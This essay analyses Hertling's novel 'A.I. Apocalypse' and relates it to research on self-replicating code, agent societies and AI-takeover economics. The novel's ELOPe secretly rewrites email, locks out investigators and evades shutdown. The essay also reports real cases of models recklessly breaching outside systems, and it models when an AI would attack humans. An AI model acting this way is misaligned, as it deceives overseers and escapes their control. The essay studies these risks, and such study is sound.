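# William Hertling's "A.I. Apocalypse" and its emergent society of AIs

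## The author, the series and the story

*A.I. Apocalypse* is a science fiction novel that the American programmer William Hertling self-published in March 2012, the second of four books in his Singularity series. A high school student writes a computer virus that can evolve, and it infects nearly every networked machine on Earth. Its descendants become separate artificial intelligences that form tribes, trade with one another and come into conflict with humanity. The human characters must choose between destroying the AIs and reaching an agreement with them. The plot gives some support to both choices, so the book is both a warning about software that slips out of control and a case for living alongside it.

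### A programmer turned novelist

Hertling came to fiction from the software industry. A Brooklyn native, he first experienced life online when he wired seven phone lines into an Apple IIe to run a chat system. He took computer science degrees at Brooklyn College in 1992 and the University of Arizona in 1994, and an MBA in 2005, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological catastrophe. According to *About*, the biography on his website, he co-founded the security company Tripwire with Gene Kim, then led social media strategy and developed web services at Hewlett-Packard. He names Cory Doctorow, William Gibson, Charles Stross and Walter Jon Williams as influences. In *William Hertling* (2015), he and the podcaster Nikola Danaylov also discussed how he was affected by reading Stross's novel *Accelerando* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Hertling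 wrote on his website that after *Accelerando*, any science fiction that ignored the singularity seemed implausible to him.

The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee. The book blogger Mal Warwick, in *After the singularity*, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann and singles out Vernor Vinge among the novelists who later explored it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a related idea, the intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Allison Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a common modern version, in which a human-level AI with plenty of computing power quickly makes itself superintelligent. Events in Hertling's second novel move just as fast, but at first blind evolution drives them, rather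 than a machine deliberately improving its own design.

The series began with an argument over lunch. Hertling argued that faster computers would inevitably lead to human-level AI. His friend replied that people would have to program it, and that they weren't clever enough to program something as clever as themselves. He challenged Hertling to describe how it could happen, and Hertling's scenario became the first novel, *Avogadro Corp*. The second, *A.I. Apocalypse*, answers the friend's objection more directly, because nobody in it programs the intelligence.

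Hertling considered raising money for *Avogadro Corp* on Kickstarter but never launched the campaign, and he published the book anyway. He dates it to December 2011 and *A.I. Apocalypse* to March 2012, which left so little time for a new cover that his designer reworked the old one. Goodreads lists March 1, 2012 as the date *A.I. Apocalypse* was first published. The Kindle edition came first, and Hertling promised print and other formats for June. He recounts in *The Last Firewall Minus Four Paragraphs* that he found a literary agent for the third book and spent eight months on revisions, partly in the hope of a film, before he gave up on traditional publishers and released it himself as well.

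The four stories are set about ten years apart. The first three don't state their dates outright, but Hertling (2013), in *The Technology Behind A.I. Apocalypse*, places *Avogadro Corp* in 2015, *A.I. Apocalypse* in 2025 and *The Last Firewall*, published in August 2013, in 2035. *The Turing Exception* (2015) closes the series. Hertling's own site sets it in 2045, although the blurb reproduced by The Cult of Me (2016), a book blog, gives 2043. In the third novel, AIs run much of the economy under a system of licenses and social reputation until one of them finds a way around it. In the fourth, a group of AIs calculates that Earth does not have room for both machines and people. Hertling regards each book as a complete story and recommends the third, the most polished, to newcomers. Readers of *A.I. Apocalypse*, though, need to know who ELOPe is.

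### How ELOPe came about

ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, starts as a feature for an email program at Avogadro, a thinly disguised Google. Engineers David Ryan and Mike Williams are building software that analyzes how a person has responded to past messages and suggests wording more likely to win that person over. It works remarkably well, but it needs thousands of times more servers than any other project at the company, and a vice president gives the team two weeks to fix that. They can't, and a few days before the deadline Ryan plants a directive in the software to maximize the project's success. ELOPe does this by secretly rewriting any company email that mentions the project.

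ELOPe then gets nearly everything it needs through persuasion. According to Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William*, a collection of reviews by the programmer John Walker, it soon has 5,000 servers from other divisions, and people who look into the project too closely find themselves locked out of their accounts. It orders weapons for an offshore data center. Ryan tries to remove his directive but can't. Williams notices only late in the book, from a pattern in the news, that ELOPe has been fostering peace agreements and steadying financial markets. Brian Barnett, in the Potomac Institute's *Book Review*, explains the turn as self-interest, because ELOPe works out that a symbiotic relationship with humans is its best route to success.

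When *A.I. Apocalypse* opens, ELOPe is powerful, mostly benign and still a secret. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2015) describes its position best. Avogadro has spun ELOPe off as a separate company with Williams in charge, and Avogadro's former chief executive is now President of the United States, probably with ELOPe's help. ELOPe runs its own data centers and the Mesh, a decentralized network of Avogadro routers that has largely replaced the internet. Avogadro gave the routers away for years, supposedly to stop carriers from favoring some traffic over the rest, and became practically the only supplier, which matters a good deal at the end of the novel.

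### Leon's virus

The disaster grows out of ELOPe's useful work against botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Alexis, a programmer in Russia, builds and runs botnets for the Russian mob. His botnet has lately shrunk to a fraction of its former size, and David Wayland (2012) notes in *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, that ELOPe is the reason. The mob blames Alexis and threatens to kill him unless he restores the botnet.

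Alexis begs for help from his nephew Leon Tsarev, a gifted student who hopes for a scholarship to study biology. Leon protests that he knows almost nothing about viruses, and he is afraid that trouble with the law would ruin his prospects. Then a large man with a heavy Russian accent stops him on the way home from school. "You will help him," the man tells him. "Be good nephew." The mob knows where Leon lives, so he gives in.

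Leon knows biology, so he models the virus on living things. It mutates as it spreads and picks up useful code from the machines it infects, much as bacteria take up genes from one another. He calls it Phage, the biologists' word for a virus that infects bacteria. He programs frantically, for about three days according to one Goodreads reader, then sends the virus to Alexis and goes to bed. Alexis loads it onto his remaining 5,000 computers.

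When Leon wakes up, almost nothing works. The Phage has filled nearly every personal device and every connected machine, and almost all network traffic consists of its mutating copies trying to spread further. In Hertling's 2025, cars have compulsory collision-avoidance systems, drones deliver packages, and a phone is also its owner's computer, so there is plenty to infect. Phones, vehicles, electronic door locks and utilities fail together, and payments, emergency services and the food supply fail with them. In his description of the book, Hertling warns that billions of people may die. At this stage the Phage has no plan against anyone. Fourmilab, reviewing the third novel, writes that the virus nearly wrecked technological civilization in twenty-four hours "without even knowing what it was doing."

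Only high-security military systems and ELOPe's private network withstand the attack. Firewalls separate the military systems from public networks. ELOPe's network detected the attack early, but it now uses much of its capacity to defend itself against a threat that keeps changing.

New York begins to burn because the fire trucks can't move. Leon realizes what will happen to him if anyone learns he wrote the virus, and he and two technically minded classmates decide to get out. They escape on an unmanned, solar-powered delivery plane that has to land before dark. They plan to fight the Phage with old computers that it cannot infect. The plan makes sense as far as it goes, because the virus spreads over the network and lives on code it finds in modern machines, and a sufficiently old computer has neither. But they think they are fighting one rogue AI, and by now there are many.

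### Contact, bargaining and war

While the teenagers are on the run, Williams and ELOPe try to understand what the virus is turning into. Its copies have begun to work together in clusters, which have become intelligent and developed their own tribes and trade. In his blog post *Book*, the venture capitalist Brad Feld (2012) recalls shouting roughly a hundred pages into the novel, where the virus has turned into a society with "a will to live", parallel to the human one. He adds that the humans are considering everything from switching the AIs off to negotiating with them.

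ELOPe, which has been watching the different populations of the Phage develop, makes first contact with them. In the process it learns who wrote the original virus, and it has Leon and his friends brought to Portland, where they join Williams. ELOPe has its own unmarked white aircraft with room for a few passengers, which Hertling modeled on the X-37B, Boeing's robotic spaceplane. An odd group of three high school students, an engineer and an AI unknown to the public now has to deal with the Phage.

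The negotiations make progress for a while. ELOPe acts as go-between, and the Phage, who already barter among themselves, begin to trade with humans too. Some acquire bodies by taking over humanoid robots. Wayland stresses how much the Phage differ from one another. They are generally aggressive and quick to see people as a threat, but they have evolved separately, and some see that they could gain from cooperation. An agreement with those Phage does not bind the others.

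The human side is divided as well. Leon and his companions want the world's computers back and are willing to befriend the Phage to get them, if that is possible. The armed forces are in more of a hurry. Hertling's launch announcement mentions a race against time and "the bungling military," and a Goodreads reader complains that the generals act on their own while the president is out of her depth. Hertling interrupts the talks before it becomes clear whether they would have produced a settlement.

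The war begins with a surprise attack led by PA-60-41, a Phage entity from the Mech War tribe. The most aggressive AIs attack ELOPe and the humans together, and the worldwide battle is over in minutes, too fast for people to follow or direct. Hertling has described two episodes of the fighting. In downtown Chicago, PA-60-41 shoots down an incoming military attack with a rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force. (Hertling admits that its presence there is "questionable.") ELOPe attacks the Lakeside Technology data center, the largest in the world at the time of writing, and aims for its distinctive cooling tower. The harm to humans seems to be enormous. One Goodreads reader, avoiding spoilers, wrote that something in the book makes the September 11 attacks look like "a momentary diversion," and was put off by how clinically Hertling describes it.

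At the end of the story, a shutdown of the Mesh stops the Phage, because a mind spread over a cluster of computers needs the network to hold it together. The shutdown is possible because Avogadro supplied practically every router in use, and anyone with the master password they all share can turn the network off. Hertling defends this as feasible, since many real routers ship with default passwords that their owners never change, and the 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had shown how common hidden backdoors are. He doesn't explain how a shutdown signal would keep spreading through a network that it is itself shutting down. The shutdown also cuts off what remained of the world's communications, for a period later called the Year of No Internet. Humanity then rebuilds its networks and, instead of banning AI, readmits it under new rules, which Leon and Williams later help to administer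 from an Institute for Applied Ethics.

### Who saves humanity, and what becomes of ELOPe

Reviewers disagree about who saves humanity. Warwick credits only ELOPe, the superintelligent AI from Avogadro. Giulio Prisco, whose 2013 review gives the fullest account of the ending, credits Leon and Williams. In Fourmilab's account, which is closer to Prisco's, the two of them work out a strategy together. These accounts are more compatible than they first appear, since ELOPe clearly does much of the fighting, while a master password seems like a weapon that people would have to choose to use. But neither Hertling's article on the book's technology nor the reviews make clear who uses it.

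ELOPe's fate is less certain. Prisco says it is destroyed, which would make sense because ELOPe operates the Mesh and would have had a great deal to lose from a shutdown. But in Barnett's summary of *The Turing Exception*, in the Potomac Institute review, ELOPe faces hard decisions beside the human heroes twenty years later. Two other descriptions of that book also suggest that ELOPe survived, though they don't name it. Hertling's blurb lists "an ancient AI" among the heroes' allies, and Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) mentions a prescient AI "who got out decades ago." Prisco wrote two years before the fourth novel appeared and could only judge by what the second one seems to show. ELOPe, or a copy of it, probably escaped around the time of the war while everyone thought it was dead. Neither Barnett nor Walker explains how.

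## How a computer virus becomes a society of AIs

Leon's virus copies itself imperfectly and picks up useful code from the machines it infects. The AIs and markets of the later chapters all develop from these two features.

### From one virus to many tribes

Copying errors give the Phage variety, but the code it borrows from infected machines matters more. Bacteria can pass a gene for antibiotic resistance to an unrelated species, which then gains in one step what its own mutations might never have produced. Similarly, a copy of the Phage that infects a machine with a fast search algorithm can immediately acquire code that a human programmer spent months getting right. As Fourmilab explains, the variants that defend themselves best and spread fastest then displace the others.

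Nobody has time to react because the Phage spreads so quickly. Suppose it starts on Alexis's 5,000 machines and the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes. After 21 doublings, or three and a half hours, it passes 10 billion (5,000 × 2²¹ is about 10.5 billion). An hour earlier, it has infected only about 160 million, which might still look like an ordinary bad outbreak. Ten minutes is a guess, and a real outbreak would slow down as uninfected machines ran short. But even if the number doubled only once an hour, the Phage would pass 10 billion in less than a day.

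That explains the spread but hardly the intelligence, since 21 generations is very few for evolution. Most of the evolution has to happen after the Phage has run out of new machines, when a variant can gain a host only by displacing another variant. Copies that work together then do better than copies on their own, and clusters of infected computers begin to act as single individuals, called multi-host entities. Fourmilab's John Walker calls this the software equivalent of multicellular life.

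Biologists call this kind of step a major transition, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of them in nearly four billion years, while the Phage completes one before Leon and his friends have stopped running. In any such transition, a part may keep reproducing for its own benefit and ruin the whole, as a cancer does. The cells of an animal mostly avoid this because they are genetically almost identical, so a cell that helps its neighbor also helps its own genes. Phage copies on neighboring machines would be close relatives too, which makes the step easier to believe. But the Phage mutates so fast that neighboring copies wouldn't stay identical for long, so Hertling's clusters would need some way to deal with copies that reproduce at the expense of the rest.

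A multi-host entity can grow by adding machines to itself or create offspring far away. There is a good physical reason to create offspring, whether or not Hertling had it in mind. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the world through optical fiber. Walker imagines the AIs running millions of times faster than human thought, and at a million times human speed, a tenth of a second is equivalent to more than a day of human thought. A mind spread over the whole planet would spend nearly all its time waiting for signals between its parts. Distant machines are more useful as a separate individual, which will then find different code on its hosts and grow less like its parent.

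Relatives still exchange algorithms and defend one another against attack, and friendly families join into tribes. The Phage also trade with strangers, because each entity has scavenged from different machines and has something the others lack. According to Rushi, a reader on Goodreads, one of the book's most interesting ideas is that trade replaces competition as the organizing principle of the AIs' civilization.

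Algorithms are hard to sell because a buyer can copy one while inspecting it, but running it uninspected may let in an attacker. The Phage therefore rely on a reputation system, a shared record of past conduct that they use to decide whom to trust and trade with. One that cheats can profit from a single deal, but nobody will trade with it again.

### Many AIs instead of one

*Avogadro Corp* had a single AI that learned about people by reading their email. Hertling told Giulio Prisco that for the sequel he wanted to "start only with AI" and see what culture emerged. The Phage have no human teachers, so their customs have to develop from their dealings with each other. Prisco supports this choice by arguing more generally that complexity breeds diversity. On that view, a network as large and varied as the world's computers would be unlikely to contain just one mind.

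Good's intelligence explosion is the obvious reason for doubt. An entity that found a way to improve itself might pull ahead of its neighbors and absorb them before they could catch up. Trade works against this in the novel, because the algorithm that gives an entity its advantage is also the most valuable thing it has to sell, and selling the algorithm ends the advantage. The outcome depends on whether improvements spread through the population faster than any one entity can build on them, and Hertling assumes that they do.

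Readers have found the beginning harder to accept. On Goodreads, a reader named Nicko doubts that about three days of rushed coding could produce a self-aware virus. Mitchell Friedman couldn't accept the first step either, though he found the later ones sensible. Another reader, Richard, however, finds an AI that emerges from the fight between viruses and antivirus software more plausible than the first novel's "glorified spelling correction routine."

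The complaint about three days is partly unfair, because Leon spends them writing a virus and never designs a mind. The harder problem is that life on Earth took billions of years to get from the first replicators to anything that could hold a conversation, and the Phage has only days. Hertling can reply that the Phage starts with all of human software to steal from. This answer holds only if the virus can make good use of the code it steals, which researchers have since been able to study.

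Nicko also finds that the AIs act like humans more because it suits the plot than because they would have evolved that way. He has a point. In a scene Rushi enjoyed, one of them announces "All your bases belong to us," a version of a badly translated line from an old video game. An AI that grew up among stolen network code has no obvious reason to make that joke. The AIs' reliance on trade and reputation is easier to defend, since strangers who deal with one another repeatedly have reasons to keep records of their dealings, whether or not they are human.

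### Experiments with self-copying programs

Researchers have used simulated evolution to solve problems since the 1960s. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray used it with no problem to solve. He built a virtual computer called Tierra, wrote a short program that could copy itself, and let its descendants mutate and compete for processor time and memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts how they diversified, with some becoming parasites and others living in symbiosis. Tierra is the closest real precedent for the Phage, because it also began with one handmade ancestor and no goal. Its programs formed a lively ecology but developed nothing resembling a mind.

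In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without even an ancestor. They filled a computer with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were working instructions. In every round the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and cut it in two again. Some instructions copied a byte from one place to another, so programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. Nobody scored the programs or chose which ones to keep.

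Even so, self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. When a replicator is joined to any other program, it overwrites that program with a copy of itself, so one replicator is enough to start a takeover. The team got similar results with other programming languages and with the instructions of a real 1970s processor. In one very minimal language, replicators never appeared, although they were possible.

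So self-copying code arises more easily than one might expect, but a follow-up by two members of the team and three other Google researchers gives Hertling less support. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a detector that recognizes a replicator before it has spread. They had to test about 5 million interacting programs on average to find one, compared with 29 million programs drawn at random. But when they drew half the bytes from the working instructions and one other useful value, random sampling needed only 94,000. (They call this roughly 25 times more efficient than the interacting system, though their counts suggest about 50.) A replicator needed interaction to spread, but interaction wasn't an especially good way to find one.

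Knierim and colleagues also blocked programs from building long sequences out of pieces that earlier programs had assembled. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. The researchers believe that biology gets great power from recombination, including the sideways gene transfer that inspired Leon. But they don't think interacting programs like these are a good model of that process, and they call finding a good computational version an open problem.

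Borrowing code from other programs is the weakest point in the Phage's evolution. A borrowed gene works in a new bacterium because nearly all bacteria read genes the same way, but a routine cut out of one program usually expects certain data in certain places and fails anywhere else. Leon would have to solve in three days, under threat from the mob, a problem specialists had not solved by July 2026. A virus that could read and adapt unfamiliar code would avoid this problem, but it would already be a fairly capable AI.

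### Experiments with groups of AI agents

The social half of Hertling's premise has held up better. To trade, the Phage need shared customs, beginning with some agreement on what a message means. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models would form such customs without a leader. They gave groups of 24 agents a list of ten letters to use as names. Randomly paired agents each picked a name, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and was never told it belonged to a group.

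With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one name by the fifteenth round. The oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents showed no preference at the start, so a population of AIs can acquire a bias that testing each member alone would not reveal.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether anything emerged. The naming game is well known and may have been in a language model's training data, so the agents could be reproducing a familiar result. This is a serious objection to a claim about spontaneous culture, and it matters even more for a comparison with the Phage, because they did not learn from sociology texts.

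Recent experiments give some support to the speed at which Hertling's AIs form a society. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached agreement did so between two and 28 times faster than the simple simulated agents of the classical game, which need a median of 2,076 interactions. One weaker model failed to agree in one of its three runs. In another run, six agents who refused to change overturned a custom that all 24 had shared, in 162 interactions. That is one run of one model, but if the Phage behave similarly, a small, stubborn tribe could change the rules for everybody.

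*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests reputation more closely by having language models play a donation game. In each round, one agent can give up an amount, *c*, so that another receives a larger amount, *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favor. But in the next round the giver becomes a recipient, and its new partner may have heard how it behaved.

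An agent that does a favor gives up *c* now and, through its good name, gains *b* one round later. If it values a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff today, giving is worthwhile when γ*b* ≥ *c*, or γ ≥ *c*/*b*. If the giver gives up 1 and the recipient gains 4, γ must be at least 1/4. This works only if news of the agent's conduct gets around and nobody knows when the game will end. In a known last round, everyone refuses to give because their reputation no longer matters. That removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

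Zhu and colleagues told their agents to look after their own long-term interests. When the agents couldn't share news, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, never gave. The researchers then let each recipient send the whole group a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation rose to 69–100 percent among the reasoning models, and from 0–36 percent to 60–99 percent among the four ordinary chat models.

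The agents also learned to give less and less to an agent that always refused requests. When the researchers added two agents that refused every request, praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models still did better than the pair because they checked the gossip against their own experience. A simple good-or-bad signal worked much worse than gossip, especially when the agents had not agreed on which signal meant good.

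This strongly supports Hertling's guess that selfish AIs could hold a market together through reputation, but it doesn't settle whether they would invent such a system. The researchers supplied the message channel and the five tones, while the Phage have to evolve theirs. Even with gossip, universal refusal also remains stable, because no agent gains by being the only one to give. And a Phage that expected someone to switch off the network soon would have little reason to honor its debts.

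### How AI arrived in the real 2025

Hertling set the story in 2025, and by then capable AI did exist, but companies had built it on purpose. They trained large models on enormous amounts of human writing, tested them and kept the versions that did best. This fits what *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, calls a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standard and control reproduction. The Phage is an almost pure case of what they call an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises on its own in an open environment.

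The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the evolution of AI so far has all been breeding. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of programs that rewrite their own code, whether a program has descendants depends on how well it does on coding tests that people chose. Boudry expects animal-like selfishness only from AIs that reproduce in the wild over thousands of generations. He thinks such AIs would be very hard to wipe out, since every failed attempt would favor the ones best at surviving it.

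He doubts that they would overrun the world, though. Some computer viruses already mutate to escape detection, but for decades defenders have always adapted long before every machine was infected. Hertling's plot requires the virus to outrun all of them in one night. At the doubling time assumed above, they might get very little warning, but that figure also assumes that nearly every machine is open to attack, which has not been true for any real virus.

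Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, are less reassured. They point out that some current systems can already copy themselves to other machines without permission. They accept that this ability didn't evolve, but they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. To evolve, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep multiplying with nobody in control.

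The real incidents of 2026 show how far trained models still are from that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. One model stopped once it realized they were.

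Each incident involved a single copy of a model. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The Phage break into machines because the variants that did so left more descendants, whereas these models did so because people had given them a target and they pursued it too persistently.

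The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot in *A Mutating AI Powered Virus*, still expects the first silicon life to be a virus. But his virus starts as a trained language model and then spreads, which reverses Hertling's order. It would not need to evolve a mind in days, and it could understand the code it found. It would also have learned from human writing, so a joke from an old video game would be much less surprising coming from it.

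## A warning about lost control or a case for coexistence

Readers draw opposite lessons from how people in the novel respond to the Phage. Some read the novel as a warning that nobody can control such software once it is loose. Others read it, and the two novels that follow, as a case for learning to live with AIs.

### The warning

In *Singularity and intelligence explosion in William Hertling's A.I. Apocalypse*, Mirenayat and Soofastaei (2015) of Universiti Putra Malaysia present Hertling as a critic of the whole idea of an intelligence explosion. They believe he wants to show that an unrestrained explosion "could annihilate everything in the world." They emphasize how much of modern life depends on networked machines that a single virus can stop. They also fear technological slavery, a phrase they take from Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician and serial killer. As evidence, they cite the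 novel's line "All your computers now belong to us." The line is probably the video-game joke that Rushi enjoyed on Goodreads, but in the novel the Phage really have taken the computers.

Mirenayat and Soofastaei don't mention ELOPe, the trade among the Phage or the ending. Without these, the virus looks like a single enemy, and the only remedy they consider is to switch it off. They quote an early plan to command the viruses to stop copying themselves and shut down. That plan comes from the part of the story in which Leon thinks he is fighting one rogue program, which is the part their interpretation fits best.

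Speed is a better argument for the warning. Fourmilab's John Walker thinks Hertling grasped how fast everything can happen once an AI runs on billions of machines, which many stories about the singularity miss. People suddenly find that they are no longer "at the peak of the cognitive pyramid." At a million times human speed, a one-hour meeting of the president's advisers would last about 114 years for the Phage, long enough for whole alliances to form and collapse. On this view, people could lose control even to friendly AIs, which would make most decisions before anyone could review them.

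Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) recall the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers usually blame on automated trading programs far simpler than today's AI agents. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, expects agents to trade with one another on a vast scale, too fast for people to supervise, and fears that a crash among them could spread to the human economy. But they conclude that people should build guardrails beforehand, which is advice for coexisting with such agents.

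### The case for coexistence

In his review for the Potomac Institute, Brian Barnett reads the novel as a lesson that AIs will differ from people and from one another, so each will interpret humans in its own way. He thinks the human characters learn this and decide to encourage AI in future but communicate with it better. He also suggests that calling such a mind "artificial" might be an insult. If he is right, AIs are not a single enemy, and some will live peacefully with people. He doesn't explain how better communication would have helped with PA-60-41, whose tribe started the war.

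*The Last Firewall* further supports this reading. Ten years after the war, Leon and Mike Williams run the Institute for Applied Ethics, which licenses and supervises every AI. The most powerful, known as Class IV, are a thousand times more intelligent than people. The Institute uses incentives to hold them to human values, and the AIs also judge each other through a reputation system. According to Fourmilab, half the population has no job, but the economy is booming, poverty is gone and everyone receives a guaranteed income.

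Coexistence works in the series because Hertling wrote it that way. But he could have ended the series with a ban on AI, and he instead imagined in some detail how people might manage without one. Whether people could manage depends partly on what the AIs stand to gain from them.

### Does trade protect the weaker side?

Suppose, for illustration, that trading with humans earns a Phage tribe 25 units of value an hour. Seizing the humans' computers would bring in 60, minus the tribe's losses from the conflict. The tribe does better by trading only if those losses exceed 35.

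Looking further ahead can make the tribe more or less likely to attack, depending on whether it still needs people. If the captured computers soon stop because nobody is running the power stations, seizure yields 60 at most, while three hours of trade yield 75. But if the computers keep yielding 60 an hour after the tribe seizes them, ten hours of possession yield 600, against 250 from trade, and the losses from conflict must exceed 350 to prevent the attack.

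Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a choice between attack and trade. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends the relationship, while an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. They therefore want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can, so that each small bargain is enforceable. An agreement not to destroy each other would be useless, since the victim of a breach could not go to court afterward.

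Their calculation counts a distant exchange as much as an immediate one. They say that discounting the future would generally mean only that trade takes more exchanges to beat attacking, but this is too optimistic. If a trader values each exchange at a fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − δ). That exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994, and a less patient trader would rather attack, however long the trade could last. The Phage might be patient enough, since they could make thousands of deals an hour, but they might not be if they expected the military to shut them down that night.

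Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer. They hope comparative advantage will delay this. Under this principle, from the economist David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor and the less productive Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they get the same meals for 25 and 45 hours, respectively.

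Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it would save anyone from a superintelligence. The arithmetic assumes that both parties go on existing, but the weaker party's work may be worth less than the resources that keep it alive. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy would have to give up about one part in two billion to leave Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, a trivial sum that he still won't hand over unless he wants something in return. To keep that sunlight, people would have to produce more with it than the AI could.

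*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, identifies a different problem, which is that Ricardo compares trading with being left alone, so both parties must be free to walk away. Horses were never free to do so, and someone who can take what he wants has no need to trade. One commenter adds that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to about 6.65 million. A similar recovery in the human population would be little comfort to the people who lived through the decline.

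The people in Hertling's novel can't walk away either, because the Phage live in their computers. But the humans can shut down the Mesh. That gives them some leverage, though of a kind Ricardo's model doesn't cover.

A 2025 debate about *Comparative advantage and AI* offers better support for Barnett. One commenter argues that trade usually fails because the two sides can't coordinate, however unequal they are. People would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood in return for never being bitten, and this would take fewer resources than exterminating them, but nobody can explain the offer to a mosquito. The Phage and the humans can negotiate once ELOPe opens communication. Another commenter replies that an AI would have to kill people only once and could use their land and energy ever after. This is the case in which captured computers keep earning, so the disagreement depends on whether the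 Phage could keep the power on by themselves.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson works out when a much stronger AI would hold back. The AI can steal everything now, gaining *S*, but then it gets only a little, *s*, in each later period because people have lost the means or the will to produce. Or it can take a moderate amount, *T*, in every period. Moderation is the better choice for the AI when δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where δ is its discount factor. If *S* is 60, *T* is 25 and *s* is 5, close to the earlier illustration, δ must be at least 35/55, or about 0.64.

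Thompson finds that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. A world of many tribes makes flight possible, which is an advantage over a world with one dominant AI. But *T* is a tax. In this version of the model, the AI never trades with people because it always gains more by taxing them, so they survive as its subjects. Even honest trade might go badly for people, since Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals.

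So trade alone is weak protection. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built a tool to demonstrate comparative advantage, accepts that it isn't enough to ensure that people flourish. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post add that he has ruled out only trade as a reason for an AI to spare people, and that it might spare them because it cares about them a little. ELOPe, which learned from human email and has mostly treated people well, is the novel's example of that possibility.

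Another commenter suggests that an AI might spare its makers to show other AIs that it can be trusted. The Phage already have the reputation system this would need. If a tribe that robbed humans lost more than 35 units an hour in business with other tribes, it would do better to trade even with people who couldn't fight back. But the other tribes would have to count robbing humans as cheating, and a skeptic in the same discussion thinks an AI might see humans as a kind of rock. Researchers could test this by taking the donation game that Zhu and colleagues used, adding members who cannot retaliate, and checking whether the agents still shun anyone who exploits those members.

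### One hostile tribe and the price of a shutdown

Barnett's point about the variety of AIs also supports reading the novel as a warning. Suppose there are 100 tribes, each with a 1 percent chance of attacking humanity in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The goodwill of the other 99 matters only if they can stop the attacker. In the novel, ELOPe fights on the human side and the battle lasts only minutes, yet the harm is enormous.

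The peaceful tribes have a reason to help, because a tribe like PA-60-41's is dangerous to them too, and the Phage already defend their friends. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract that gives AIs legal rights, partly to protect them from one another. The outcome depends on whether prepared defenders can usually hold off a determined attacker. Hertling's evidence is mixed, since the Phage overran most of the world's computers in a night but failed to take ELOPe's network or the best-protected military ones.

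Preparing to strike first could also make enemies of tribes that had not yet chosen a side. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or act against it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The outcome depends on Δ, the AI's expected gain from confrontation over leaving people alone. If Δ is below zero and people trust the AI, it does best by cooperating. Once Δ reaches zero, conflict is the only stable outcome. An AI that expects an attack soon has a higher Δ, so the generals' impatience in the novel could help cause the war they fear. The master password has the same drawback if the Phage know about it.

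People also need to know whom they are fighting. *Infinite Potential*, from the research organization RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible. Hertling's characters would have only minutes to tell the attackers from tribes that still wanted to trade. Shutting down the Mesh avoids the problem only because it hits every tribe, including those that kept their agreements.

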